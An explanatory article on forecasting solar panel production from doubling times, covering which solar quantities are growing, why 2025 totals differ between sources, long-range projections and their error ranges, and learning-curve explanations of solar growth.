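# Forecasting solar panel production from a doubling time, and where such forecasts go wrong

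## What a doubling time measures, and which solar quantity is doubling

A solar panel, or photovoltaic (PV) module, turns sunlight directly into electricity. The world installed about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of panels in 2000 and close to 700 GW in 2025. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. Forecasters often describe growth like this by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. To make a forecast, they measure the doubling time over some past period and assume that the doublings will continue, sometimes for decades. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding exactly what is doubling.

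### From a growth rate to a doubling time

If a quantity grows by a fraction g every year, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. ln(1 + g) is the continuous growth rate r in the exponential curve Q(t) = Q₀e^(rt), so T = ln 2 / r is the same formula.

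Growth of 41% a year means a doubling time of two years, 26% means three, and 12% means about six. Slowing from 41% to 26% therefore adds one year to the doubling time, while a similar drop from 26% to 12% adds three. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well for slow growth but badly for solar. At 41% it gives 1.7 years instead of two, an error that more than triples the projected total over 20 years. A quantity that isn't growing has no doubling time, and one that is shrinking has a halving time instead, which is a little over eight years for a decline of 8% a year.

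A solar doubling time means little unless the forecaster says which period it comes from. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026) reports that annual installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Taken one year at a time, those rates correspond to doubling times of 1.1, 2.5 and 6.1 years. Compounded over all three years, they give a doubling time of 2.1 years.

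### Five quantities that forecasts confuse

The forecaster also has to say what is growing. "Solar" can refer to at least five things, and they did not all grow at the same pace in 2025. The table below takes its factory figures from Jäger-Waldau (2026), in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, a yearly review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The figures for installations and the fleet come from *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) by IEA PVPS, a photovoltaics research programme under the International Energy Agency (IEA). The electricity figure is the one SolarPower Europe uses.

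| Quantity | What it counts | 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing capacity | Panels that existing factories could make in a year at full operation | 1,635 GW a year | about 16% | 4.6 years |
| Production | Panels made in the year, installed or not | 878 GW | about 15% | 5.0 years |
| Annual installations | Panels put into service in the year | 698 GW | 16% | 4.7 years |
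| Fleet | All panels in service at the end of the year | 2,974 GW | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Electricity generated | Energy from the fleet over the year | 2,778 TWh | 30% | 2.6 years |

Two entries are rougher than they look. The growth in manufacturing capacity combines two sources, comparing Jäger-Waldau's figure with the 1,405 GW a year that *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025) reports for 2024. The production figure mostly counts cells, the light-converting parts inside a panel, and lies within an estimated range of 850 to 900 GW.

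Manufacturing capacity can far exceed production, and in 2025 it was nearly twice as large. Jäger-Waldau adds that a good part of this capacity consists of older production lines that are very likely no longer competitive.

Production in turn exceeds recorded installations. Some panels are still in warehouses or on ships at the end of the year. Others replace old panels in existing plants, so they count as shipments but often not as new installations. Official statistics also miss some rooftop panels. SolarPower Europe reports that Pakistan imported over 50 GW of panels in five years. The country's official scheme for connecting rooftop systems registered only 3.7 GW in 2025.

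The widest gap in growth rates is between the fleet and everything upstream of it. Annual installations are a flow and the fleet is the stock they fill. If retirements are small, as they still are, then

fleet growth in a year = installations during the year / fleet at the start of the year

For 2025 that is 698 / 2,276, or 31%. The formula doesn't depend on whether installations rose or fell from the year before.

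If installations grow at a steady rate g for long enough, the fleet's growth rate converges to g too. If factories also expand in step and panels keep the same average output, all five quantities share one doubling time, and a forecaster can use any of them in place of the others. The fleet then settles at (1 + g)/g times the latest year's installations, which is 3.4 times at 41% annual growth and about 7 times at 16%. At the end of 2025 the fleet was 4.3 times the year's installations, because so much of it dated from the boom of the previous three years. Even if installations kept growing at 16%, the fleet's growth would gradually fall from 31% toward 16%.

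If installations instead stay at 698 GW a year, they never double again, but total installed capacity still grows by 23% in the first year and doubles in 4.3 years. The next doubling takes 8.5 years.

Something close to this happened in 2012. Annual installations fell from 31.7 GW to 30.0 GW, according to Masson and colleagues, while total installed capacity grew 42%, from 72 GW to 102 GW. A forecaster who tracked only total capacity would have calculated a doubling time of about two years, even though the market was shrinking.

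If a forecast assumes that panel production doubles every 2.6 years, the fleet's pace in 2025, it will predict a 14-fold increase over ten years, compared with a fourfold increase at production's own pace.

Strictly, the fleet excludes panels that owners have retired, but many countries do not track retirements consistently, according to IEA PVPS, so their published totals are closer to a sum of everything ever installed. The error is small while most panels are young.

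### Rated output and average output

The gigawatts in these figures measure rated output, which is what panels produce under standard full sunlight. Panels seldom get that much light, and their average output is far lower because of night, cloud and low sun. The ratio of average to rated output is called the capacity factor.

The world's capacity factor follows from the numbers above. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 2,778 TWh is an average of 317 GW. By SolarPower Europe's count, the fleet grew from 2.2 TW to 2.9 TW during 2025, so it averaged about 2.55 TW and its capacity factor was roughly 12%. IEA PVPS estimates that the fleet at the end of 2025 could generate 3,378 TWh in a full year, which implies 13%. That estimate is deliberately optimistic, because it assumes near-ideal siting and leaves out curtailment, the switching off of plants when the grid cannot use their power. At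 capacity factors of 12% to 13%, a terawatt of panels generates about as much energy in a year as 120 to 130 GW running continuously.

Electricity generation therefore doubles as fast as installed capacity only if the capacity factor stays constant. Generation also lags capacity slightly, because panels that go into service in December add almost nothing to that year's total.

### Why sources disagree about the same year

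Panels produce direct current (DC), which an inverter converts into the alternating current (AC) that grids carry. Developers of large plants usually buy inverters with a lower rating than the panels. Panels rarely reach their full rating, and they are now so cheap that it pays to add more and fill a limited grid connection for more hours of the day. Most recent large plants have between 1.1 and 1.5 watts of panels for each watt of inverter, according to IEA PVPS, and some plants with batteries exceed 1.7. One Indian project has 600 MW of panels and an AC rating of 350 MW, and a statistician could correctly record its capacity as either figure.

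This is one of the main reasons why totals for 2025 range so widely:

- The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) counted 511 GW of new solar, as reported in pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026).
- IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) has additions passing 600 GW for the first time.
- The energy think tank Ember arrived at 647 GW, the figure in PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* (2026).
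- SolarPower Europe has 664 GW.
- Jäger-Waldau has 697 GW and IEA PVPS 698 GW.

The difference between AC and DC ratings does not fully explain why the totals differ. IRENA's data represent the "maximum net generating capacity" of installations, mostly those connected by the end of the year, according to Our World in Data's *Total solar capacity* (2026). For a solar plant, that is closer to the inverter's rating than to the panels'. SolarPower Europe reports DC capacity but leaves out systems with no grid connection. IEA PVPS also reports DC capacity, but it includes off-grid systems and adds its experts' estimates of what official statistics miss. Those estimates raise its total from 608 GW to 698 GW. About 65 GW of that 90 GW increase comes from uncertainty about a single conversion factor, the ratio of panel to inverter capacity in China's large plants. This adjustment is larger than the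 56 GW that India, the largest national market after China, installed that year.

Growth rates are much less sensitive to these differences than totals are. The highest total is more than a third above the lowest, yet each of these organisations that gives a growth rate for 2025 puts it between 12% and 16%, and IRENA's figures imply growth of 13% from 452 GW a year earlier. A constant conversion factor cancels out when one year is divided by another, but a changing one affects the growth rate. If the typical ratio of panel capacity to inverter capacity rose from 1.2 to 1.4 over ten years, DC installations would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than AC installations.

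Mixing sources causes much larger errors. Comparing IRENA's total for 2024 with IEA PVPS's for 2025 makes installations seem to have grown by 54%, which implies a spurious doubling time of 1.6 years. Mixing sources also distorts capacity factors. IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights 2026* (2026) puts the fleet at 2,397 GW at the end of 2025. With 511 GW added during the year, about 2,140 GW was in service on average, and dividing the same electricity by that smaller fleet gives a capacity factor of about 15% instead of 12%. For panel production, the DC figure is the useful one because it measures the capacity of the panels themselves.

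### Solar growth from 2000 to 2026

The table below uses the IEA PVPS series, in DC, for every row except the last. Figures to 2024 come from Masson and colleagues, and those for 2025 come from the IEA PVPS snapshot. The snapshot also revised some earlier years slightly upward, so the last fleet figure is about 15 GW higher than the rows above it would give. The series contains no United States panels before 2004, so the earliest figures are a little low. The last row is SolarPower Europe's forecast for 2026, and its growth rate is calculated from that organisation's own figure of 664 GW for 2025.

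| Year | Annual installations (GW) | Growth | Fleet at year end (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.20 | 82% | 0.57 |
| 2001 | 0.22 | 12% | 0.79 |
| 2002 | 0.37 | 67% | 1.2 |
| 2003 | 0.43 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 2004 | 1.1 | 164% | 2.7 |
| 2005 | 1.4 | 25% | 4.2 |
| 2006 | 1.5 | 2% | 5.6 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 71% | 8.1 |
| 2008 | 6.9 | 178% | 15 |
| 2009 | 8.3 | 19% | 23 |
| 2010 | 17 | 109% | 41 |
| 2011 | 32 | 83% | 72 |
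| 2012 | 30 | −5% | 102 |
| 2013 | 38 | 26% | 140 |
| 2014 | 40 | 6% | 180 |
| 2015 | 51 | 26% | 231 |
| 2016 | 77 | 51% | 308 |
| 2017 | 103 | 35% | 411 |
| 2018 | 109 | 6% | 520 |
| 2019 | 114 | 4% | 634 |
| 2020 | 146 | 29% | 780 |
| 2021 | 173 | 19% | 953 |
| 2022 | 242 | 39% | 1,195 |
| 2023 | 465 | 92% | 1,660 |
| 2024 | 601 | 29% | 2,261 |
| 2025 | 698 | 16% | 2,974 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 612 | −8% | about 3,500 |

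Over the 25 years, installations doubled every 2.1 years on average and the fleet every 2.0, the pace that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made well known. Few individual years matched that average. Installations doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2010, every 3.2 years from 2010 to 2020, and every 2.2 years from 2020 to 2025. Over the same three periods, the fleet's doubling time lengthened from 1.6 years to 2.3 and then 2.6.

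The unevenness comes largely from a few countries taking turns as the largest market. Japan had more panels than any other country in 2000, about 0.33 GW. Germany became the leading market in the following years, and its annual installations rose from 0.14 GW in 2003 to 7.4 GW in 2010. Spain installed 3.3 GW in 2008 and almost nothing the year after. Italy's installations fell from 9.5 GW in 2011 to 3.7 GW in 2012, a drop large enough to make annual world installations fall too. China then became the dominant buyer, and when its installations fell from 53 GW in 2017 to 30 GW in 2019, growth in annual world installations slowed to single-digit percentages. China installed about 415 GW in 2025, some 60% of the world total.

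Growth was 12% in 2001 and even lower in 2006, 2014, 2018 and 2019, but faster growth has always followed so far. This is a reason not to assume that the 16% growth in 2025 marks a lasting slowdown, though a market of 700 GW may not recover as easily as one of 0.2 GW.

SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall to 612 GW in 2026, within a range of 501 to 724 GW, mainly because China has changed how it pays for solar power. In December 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast a smaller drop, to 649 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). BloombergNEF's lead solar analyst, Jenny Chase, repeated in June 2026 that installations would fall, according to pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026). But Jäger-Waldau, writing early in 2026, cites forecasts as high as 750 GW.

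SolarPower Europe and BloombergNEF both describe the expected fall in annual installations as the first in records going back to 2000. The IEA PVPS series shows an earlier fall of 5% in 2012, which is small enough that a different counting method could remove it. If 612 GW is installed in 2026, total installed capacity would still grow by about a fifth that year.

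## From a doubling time to a projection decades ahead

A long-range projection starts with a level of annual production and a doubling time. The forecaster uses these to calculate production in each future year, adds up the yearly output, subtracts the panels that have worn out, and converts the remaining capacity into energy. The example below starts from 0.7 TW a year in 2025 and runs to 2050. It treats production and installations as equal, which is a fair approximation over 25 years because manufacturers can't stockpile unsold panels indefinitely.

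### The steps of the calculation

The starting value is uncertain. A figure of 0.7 TW matches both the IEA PVPS total for installations and the 706 GW of panel shipments in an industry roadmap, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. But Enerdata's *The new Global Reality for PV Module Manufacturers* (2026) puts tracked shipments at 643 GW, while Jäger-Waldau puts production at 878 GW. Enerdata also reports that shipments fell by 6% in 2025, a year in which Jäger-Waldau reports that production rose.

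A wrong starting value causes a limited error, though. Starting from 878 GW instead of 643 GW raises every later figure by 37%, which is less growth than occurs in half a doubling time.

From a starting production P₀ and a doubling time T, production after t years is

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T)

If production doubles every three years, it doubles 8.3 times in the 25 years to 2050. It grows by a factor of 323 and reaches 226 TW a year.

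The next step is to add up the yearly output. If g is the annual growth rate, which is 26% for a three-year doubling time, then

panels made from 2026 to 2050 = P₀ × (1 + g)/g × [(1 + g)^25 − 1]

This comes to 1,091 TW, on top of the 3 TW already in service at the end of 2025. Half of the new panels would be made in the last three years of the projection, because each doubling period adds about as much as all earlier ones together.

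When growth is fast, the assumed panel lifetime barely affects the projection, because the panels being retired date from years when production was much smaller. If every panel lasts exactly 25 years, the whole 2025 fleet will be gone by the end of 2050, which removes 3 TW out of 1,094, or 0.3%. The real figure could be higher, since IEA PVPS cites industry surveys in which owners of large plants replace their panels after only 12 to 15 years. Even with a 15-year life, retirements would remove just 3% of all panels ever made. With a six-year doubling time, the same 15-year life would remove 15%, and lifetimes matter even more once growth stops.

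To estimate the panels' average output, the forecaster multiplies their total capacity by a capacity factor. At 12%, roughly the world's actual figure for 2025, 1,091 TW of panels would deliver 131 TW on average. This assumes that grids can take all the power and that future panels go to sites as sunny as today's.

The last step is to compare the projected output with the world's total energy use, which averages roughly 20 TW, counting fuels before any conversion losses. Electricity demand alone averages 3.5 TW, based on the IEA PVPS figure of 30,844 TWh a year. With a three-year doubling time, solar panels in 2050 would therefore deliver more than six times the total energy people use today.

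The table repeats the calculation for four doubling times. The land figures assume 200 watts of panels per square metre and no gaps between them.

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Production in 2050 (TW a year) | Fleet at the end of 2050 (TW) | Average output (TW) | Output relative to world energy use today | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 4,050 | 13,800 | 1,660 | 83 times | 46% |
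| 3 years | 26% | 226 | 1,090 | 131 | 6.5 times | 3.7% |
| 4 years | 19% | 53 | 330 | 40 | 2 times | 1.1% |
| 6 years | 12% | 13 | 109 | 13 | 0.65 times | 0.4% |

A doubling time of two years is close to solar's average since 2000, so the first row continues the long-run trend. That projection would require an implausible amount of land. Standard full sunlight delivers 1,000 watts per square metre, so a panel that converts 20% of it has a rated output of 200 watts per square metre. At that rating, the fleet would cover 58 million square kilometres by the middle of 2050, roughly 40% of the world's land, and 46% by the end of that year. It would cover all of it early in 2053. Doubling the panels' efficiency would delay that date by only two years.

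The three-year projection barely passes the land test. Its panels would cover 5.5 million square kilometres, more than the area of the European Union. It is harder to see who would buy so much power.

Even the slowest case in the table, a six-year doubling time, gives 109 TW of panels by 2050, well above the 60 to 80 TW required in the energy planning scenarios that Jäger-Waldau cites. Steady growth would reach 60 to 80 TW by then with a doubling time of seven to eight and a half years.

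Yet Jäger-Waldau also writes that installations would have to reach 2.25 TW a year by 2030 to be on track for a fully renewable energy supply in 2050. Reaching that rate from 0.7 TW a year takes 1.7 doublings in five years, a doubling time of three years. The two figures are compatible only if growth slows sharply after 2030, so no single doubling time can describe the whole path. If installations rose to 2.25 TW a year and then stayed there, the world would install about 52 TW between 2026 and 2050.

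### Why the amount is more sensitive than the date

Between the first and last rows of the table, the doubling time triples and production in 2050 falls by a factor of more than 300. The reason is that T sits in the exponent. Taking logarithms of the production formula gives

ln P = ln P₀ + (t/T) × ln 2

and differentiating with respect to T gives

dP/P = −(t/T) × ln 2 × (dT/T)

A small percentage error in the doubling time therefore produces a percentage error in projected production that is larger by a factor of about 0.69 times the number of doublings. Over 25 years with a three-year doubling time, that factor is 5.8, so a doubling time that is 1% too short makes the projection about 6% too high.

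For larger errors the exact formula is safer. If the true doubling time is k times the assumed one, and the forecast contains n assumed doublings, then the forecast is too high by a factor of

2^(n × (1 − 1/k))

If the doubling time turns out to be 3.3 years instead of three, production in 2050 is 134 TW a year instead of 226, or 41% less. After only ten years, the same change makes production 19% less. The percentage error grows with the number of doublings, so fast-growing technologies are harder to project than slow ones over the same period.

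Dates behave differently. Solving the production formula for the time at which production reaches a given target gives

t = T × log₂(target/P₀)

Here T is a plain multiplier. A doubling time 10% longer means a wait 10% longer, whatever the target.

Replacing worn-out panels in a fleet of 75 TW would take 3 TW of production a year if each panel lasted 25 years. To reach that level from 0.7 TW a year, production has to double 2.1 times. That would take 4.2 years at a two-year doubling time, 6.3 years at three, 8.4 at four and 12.6 at six. Forecasters who disagree by a factor of 300 about production in 2050 would therefore disagree by about eight years about when it passes 3 TW a year.

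The advantage shrinks for distant targets. Reaching 100 TW a year takes 7.2 doublings, so the same range of doubling times puts that target 14 to 43 years away. An error in the starting value also changes the projected date. The gap between 643 GW and 878 GW is 0.45 of a doubling, or a little over a year if production doubles every three years.

A forecaster who trusts the trend can estimate when production will reach a few times its present level, but can infer very little from it about how much will be produced in a distant year.

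### How the doubling time depends on the years chosen

The forecaster has to estimate the doubling time from past data, and fitting one assumes that growth is exponential. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies of trend extrapolation, note that success depends on selecting a suitable curve. Even if the exponential is the right curve, the estimate depends heavily on which years go into the fit.

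A doubling time from a single year is useless for projecting production decades ahead. The one-year doubling times for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 1.1, 2.5 and 6.1 years. Applied to production of 0.7 TW a year, they give about 3.3 million TW, 720 TW and 12 TW a year in 2050. The first figure is nearly 20 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Differences in counting also affect the projection. Using IEA PVPS's growth rate for 2025 instead of SolarPower Europe's raises the 2050 figure from 12 TW to 29 TW.

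Longer periods average out the booms and slumps, and there are two common ways to calculate a growth rate from them. The simpler one uses only the first and last years and finds the steady growth rate that connects them. The other, linear regression, fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the yearly figures. The next table shows projections from both methods, using the IEA PVPS series of annual installations and starting from 0.7 TW.

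| Years fitted | Doubling time from first and last year | Production in 2050 (TW a year) | Doubling time from regression | Production in 2050 (TW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | 2.2 years | 1,700 | 2.0 years | 4,300 |
| 2015–2025 | 2.6 years | 490 | 2.7 years | 390 |
| 2005–2025 | 2.2 years | 1,600 | 2.4 years | 990 |

All six doubling times lie between 2.0 and 2.7 years, which looks like good agreement. The projections differ by a factor of 11.

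With data from the last five years, the choice of method alone changes the result by a factor of 2.5. Regression gives the most weight to changes in the middle of the period, where the 92% jump of 2023 falls. The first-and-last method weights every year's change equally, but it depends entirely on two data points, either of which could be unusual.

A longer period isn't automatically better, because the market of 2005 had little in common with today's. Installations grew twelvefold between 2005 and 2010, mostly in a few European countries with generous subsidies, and the 20-year fit extends that growth to 2050. The ten-year fit leaves it out and, with the first-and-last method, projects less than a third as much production.

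The fit also shifts as new data arrive. At the end of 2021, a forecaster using the previous ten years would have found a doubling time of 4.1 years. Two years later the same method gave 2.8 years.

The projection may soon shift again. If installations fall by 8% in 2026, as SolarPower Europe expects, the ten-year doubling time will lengthen from 2.6 to 3.3 years. Together with the lower starting point, that single year's change would cut projected production in 2050 by almost four-fifths, from 490 TW to about 105 TW.

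Other measures of solar growth give similar doubling times over about a decade. Jäger-Waldau reports that production grew by an average of 29.6% a year between 2014 and 2025, a doubling time of 2.7 years. The fleet also doubled every 2.7 years between 2015 and 2025.

A fit to the fleet is not more reliable just because the data points lie closer to a smooth curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows why by comparing yearly production with cumulative production, the running total of everything made so far, for 51 products. The running total grows more smoothly because adding up the years evens out their swings, but this adds no information about the future. For solar panels, the running total's yearly growth varied about two-thirds as much as that of production.

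Market forecasts imply much slower growth than any of these fits. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) gives a central forecast of 864 GW of annual installations in 2030, a doubling time of 13 years from 2025. A year earlier, SolarPower Europe's *Global Market Outlook for Solar Power 2025-2029* (2025) projected 930 GW by 2029, a doubling time of just under eight years. These forecasts allow for policy changes and crowded grids, which a fitted trend ignores, but they cover only five years and give no growth rate for the decades after that.

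### An error formula for trend forecasts

Comparing different fits shows that the projection is uncertain without saying how uncertain. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the likely error of a trend forecast and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies. Their model starts from the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, and assumes that it changes each year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n:

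y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks have an average of zero and a standard deviation K, which measures how erratic the technology is. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent. After an unusually good year, the trend continues from the new level, whereas in a regression a good year is a temporary departure from a fixed line.

The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. In that average all the intermediate years cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last data points. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the estimate. Its error then has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of

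K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so after τ years the variances add up to τK². A forecaster who knew the true growth rate would still face this part of the error.

The second term, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated growth rate. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast applies the same estimated rate every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large.

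The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, the term from error in the estimated growth rate is larger. For a 25-year forecast from ten yearly changes, the terms are 25 and 62.5, so over 70% of the variance comes from error in the estimated growth rate.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates. They estimated each technology's trend from five yearly changes and forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m predicts, but were about twice as large as the simple model implies.

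Their explanation is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a correlation between successive years to the model, choosing its strength to match the observed errors, and the model then fit well across nearly all horizons. At the longest horizons, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though there was little data there.

They also tested how much history to use. Errors shrank as the fitting period lengthened from four yearly changes to 16, the longest for which they had a reasonable number of technologies. That favours long fitting periods, at least for costs.

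Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop, so the sample probably makes the method look better than it is.

### The formula applied to solar installations

Farmer and Lafond derived and tested this formula for costs, so using it for solar production assumes that it works for production too. There is some precedent, since Lafond and colleagues model production in the same way, as a random walk with drift, to explain why cumulative production is so smooth. But they too forecast costs, and they take future production as known.

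From 2015 to 2025, the logarithm of annual installations rose by an average of 0.262 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.6 years. The ten yearly changes have a standard deviation K of 0.18. Lafond and colleagues measured a similar value, 0.20, for solar panel production over 41 years.

For 2050, τ is 25 and m is 10, so

variance = 0.18² × (25 + 25²/10) = 0.0324 × 87.5 = 2.8

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 1.68. Because the model works in logarithms, an error of that size means multiplying or dividing the forecast by e^1.68, which is about 5.4. The table gives the results for four dates.

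| Year | Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/10 | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Central projection (TW a year) | Range of one standard deviation (TW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.75–1.1 |
| 2030 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.49 | 2.6 | 1.6–4.2 |
| 2035 | 10 | 20 | 0.81 | 9.6 | 4.3–21 |
| 2050 | 25 | 87.5 | 1.68 | 490 | 90–2,600 |

About a third of outcomes should fall outside ranges like these. A 95% range for 2050, which also allows for the uncertainty in K, runs from 11 TW to 22,000 TW a year.

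Even that range is probably too narrow, because solar's good and bad years also come in runs. Growth was in single digits in 2018 and 2019, and above the ten-year average in 2022 and 2023. With the year-to-year correlation that Farmer and Lafond found for costs, one standard deviation in 2050 becomes a factor of about ten instead of 5.4, and the range widens to 50 to 5,000 TW.

The first row of the table can soon be checked. A fall of 8% in 2026 would put installations at about 0.64 TW, well below the range for that year. The model gives a result that low or lower a chance of about one in twenty. Such a result could be bad luck, or it could mean that the average growth of the past ten years no longer applies.

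A longer record shrinks the second term but, for solar, widens the forecast range. With 20 yearly changes, the sum for 2050 falls from 87.5 to 56. But installations almost tripled in 2008 and more than doubled in 2010, and including those years raises K to 0.28. One standard deviation is then a factor of eight. The formula assumes that growth and volatility stay constant, and solar's record doesn't fit that assumption well.

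The formula has a more basic problem with volumes, because its random walk has no upper limit. A cost can fall by 10% a year for a very long time, since it only gets closer to zero, but growing production eventually reaches a limit in land or, much sooner, in demand. The upper range for 2050 therefore includes more panels than would fit on the Earth's land. The upper half of the range is much less credible than the lower half, and the central projection is probably too high as well.

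The formula is more useful for nearer dates. If the ten-year trend continues, production will pass 3 TW a year about 5.6 years after 2025, with a range of 2029 to 2033 if we allow one standard deviation either way. This estimate still assumes that annual demand for panels will more than quadruple.

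## What lets panel production double, and the limits on its speed

The usual explanation for solar's repeated doublings is a feedback between price and volume, which Our World in Data's *Learning curves* calls a virtuous cycle. As manufacturers make more panels, they learn to make them more cheaply. Lower prices make panels worth buying in more places, so sales grow, and the revenue pays for more factories.

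### How prices fall as production accumulates

Researchers have measured the first half of this loop, the fall in price, far better than the second. They describe it with a learning curve, or Wright's law, after the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright, who found the pattern in aircraft costs in 1936:

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

C is the cost per watt, Q is the total of panels ever made, and C₀ and Q₀ are their starting values. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

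Lafond and colleagues estimated an exponent b of 0.38 for solar panels, which gives a learning rate of 23%. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) reports a rate of 20% over four decades. More recent fits give higher rates, with 26.7% in *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) and 26.0% for 1976 to 2025 in the solar industry's technology roadmap (ITRPV, 2026).

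Our World in Data reports that panel prices fell 19.3% with each doubling of total capacity, but this is an arithmetic error, and its own figures give 23.7%. Between 1976 and 2019, the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt while total capacity doubled 20.9 times. At 19.3% per doubling, panels would still have cost about $1.20 per watt in 2019.

The learning rate also depends on which years are included in the fit. For 2006 to 2025 alone, ITRPV finds a rate of 40.8%. Louwen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make cells, which held prices up around 2008, and a later glut of both polysilicon and panels, which pushed prices below the long-run curve. All these studies use selling prices because manufacturers rarely publish their costs. A fit that begins in a shortage and ends in a glut therefore counts shrinking profit margins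 as learning, and margins can't keep shrinking. In 2025 the price rose from about 8 to 9 cents per watt, even though cumulative panel shipments grew by 29%.

Some of the technical gains also have limits. Philipps and Warmuth report that commercial silicon panels improved from about 17% efficiency to just under 25% in ten years. That improvement alone cuts the cost per watt by about 30% if a square metre of panel costs the same to make. ITRPV forecasts a much smaller gain over the next ten years, with conventional panels rising from 23.5% for today's most common type to at most 26.3%. Larger gains would need tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing materials.

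### How strongly demand must respond to price

If production has been doubling every three years for some time, the total number of panels ever made also doubles every three years. At a 23% learning rate, the price then falls by 23% in those three years. For the loop to sustain this growth by itself, that price cut must double annual sales.

Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If sales are proportional to C^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity, they double when

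ε = ln 2 / −ln(1 − learning rate) = 1/b

At a learning rate of 23%, the required elasticity is 2.6. The formula doesn't include the doubling time, so the loop needs the same elasticity to sustain growth whether production doubles every two years or every six.

| Learning rate | Exponent b | Elasticity required | Price after eight more doublings, from 9 cents per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 | 1.5 cents |
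| 23% | 0.38 | 2.6 | 1.1 cents |
| 26% | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.8 cents |
| 40.8% | 0.76 | 1.3 | 0.1 cents |

An elasticity of 2.6 is a demanding condition, and the result is very sensitive to it. Combining the learning curve with the demand curve gives

dQ/dt = k × Q^(bε)

where k is a constant. Growth is exponential only if bε equals exactly 1. With an elasticity of 2 and a learning rate of 23%, each doubling of Q takes 18% longer than the one before. If Q starts out growing at the pace of a three-year doubling, annual production rises about 16-fold in 25 years, compared with 323-fold under steady doubling. With an elasticity of 3, growth keeps speeding up, and the formula predicts infinite production after 31 years.

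The price loop therefore does not explain a constant doubling time well. Something else must also be raising demand, such as rising incomes, electrification or subsidies. If demand would grow 5% a year even at constant prices, the elasticity needed for a three-year doubling falls from 2.6 to 2.1. With an elasticity of only 1, demand at constant prices would have to grow 15% a year.

Buyers also respond to the cost of a whole solar plant, of which panels are only a part. Golden (2013), in *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, puts wiring, inverters, installation and permits at a third of the total at that time. If those costs stay fixed, a 23% cut in panel prices lowers the total by only 15%, and the elasticity with respect to total cost has to be about 4. As panels become a smaller part of the total, further cuts in their price have less effect.

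The loop provides money for expansion as long as the elasticity is above 1. Based on ITRPV's figures of 706 GW shipped and 9 cents per watt, annual panel sales are about $64 billion. If volume doubles while the price falls by 23%, revenue grows by 54%.

### Why the data can't show which causes which

When total production grows at a steady rate r, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time. If cost follows a learning curve with exponent b, the logarithm of cost falls in a straight line too, at the rate b × r. A straight line therefore fits the logarithm of cost equally well against time or against the logarithm of total production.

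Solar comes close to this case. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, total production grew at a continuous rate of 0.318 a year. Multiplying that rate by 0.38 gives a predicted cost decline of 0.121 a year, which matches the measured decline. Across the 51 products they studied, the learning curve gave only slightly better forecasts than a plain time trend, even though it used actual future production.

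The causation could also run the other way, with lower costs raising production. Suppose panel costs fell at this rate purely because of research elsewhere in the electronics industry, and demand had an elasticity of 2.6. Production would then grow at about 0.32 a year, and a plot of cost against total production would show a 23% learning rate, even though production had no effect on cost.

Our World in Data cites a study of the Second World War by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer that avoids this problem. The war drove demand for weapons regardless of their price. Their costs fell faster as production rose, then returned to a slower decline after the war. This is good evidence that production can lower costs, but it doesn't show how much of solar's price fall came from production. A government that subsidises panels to make them cheaper relies on that share being large.

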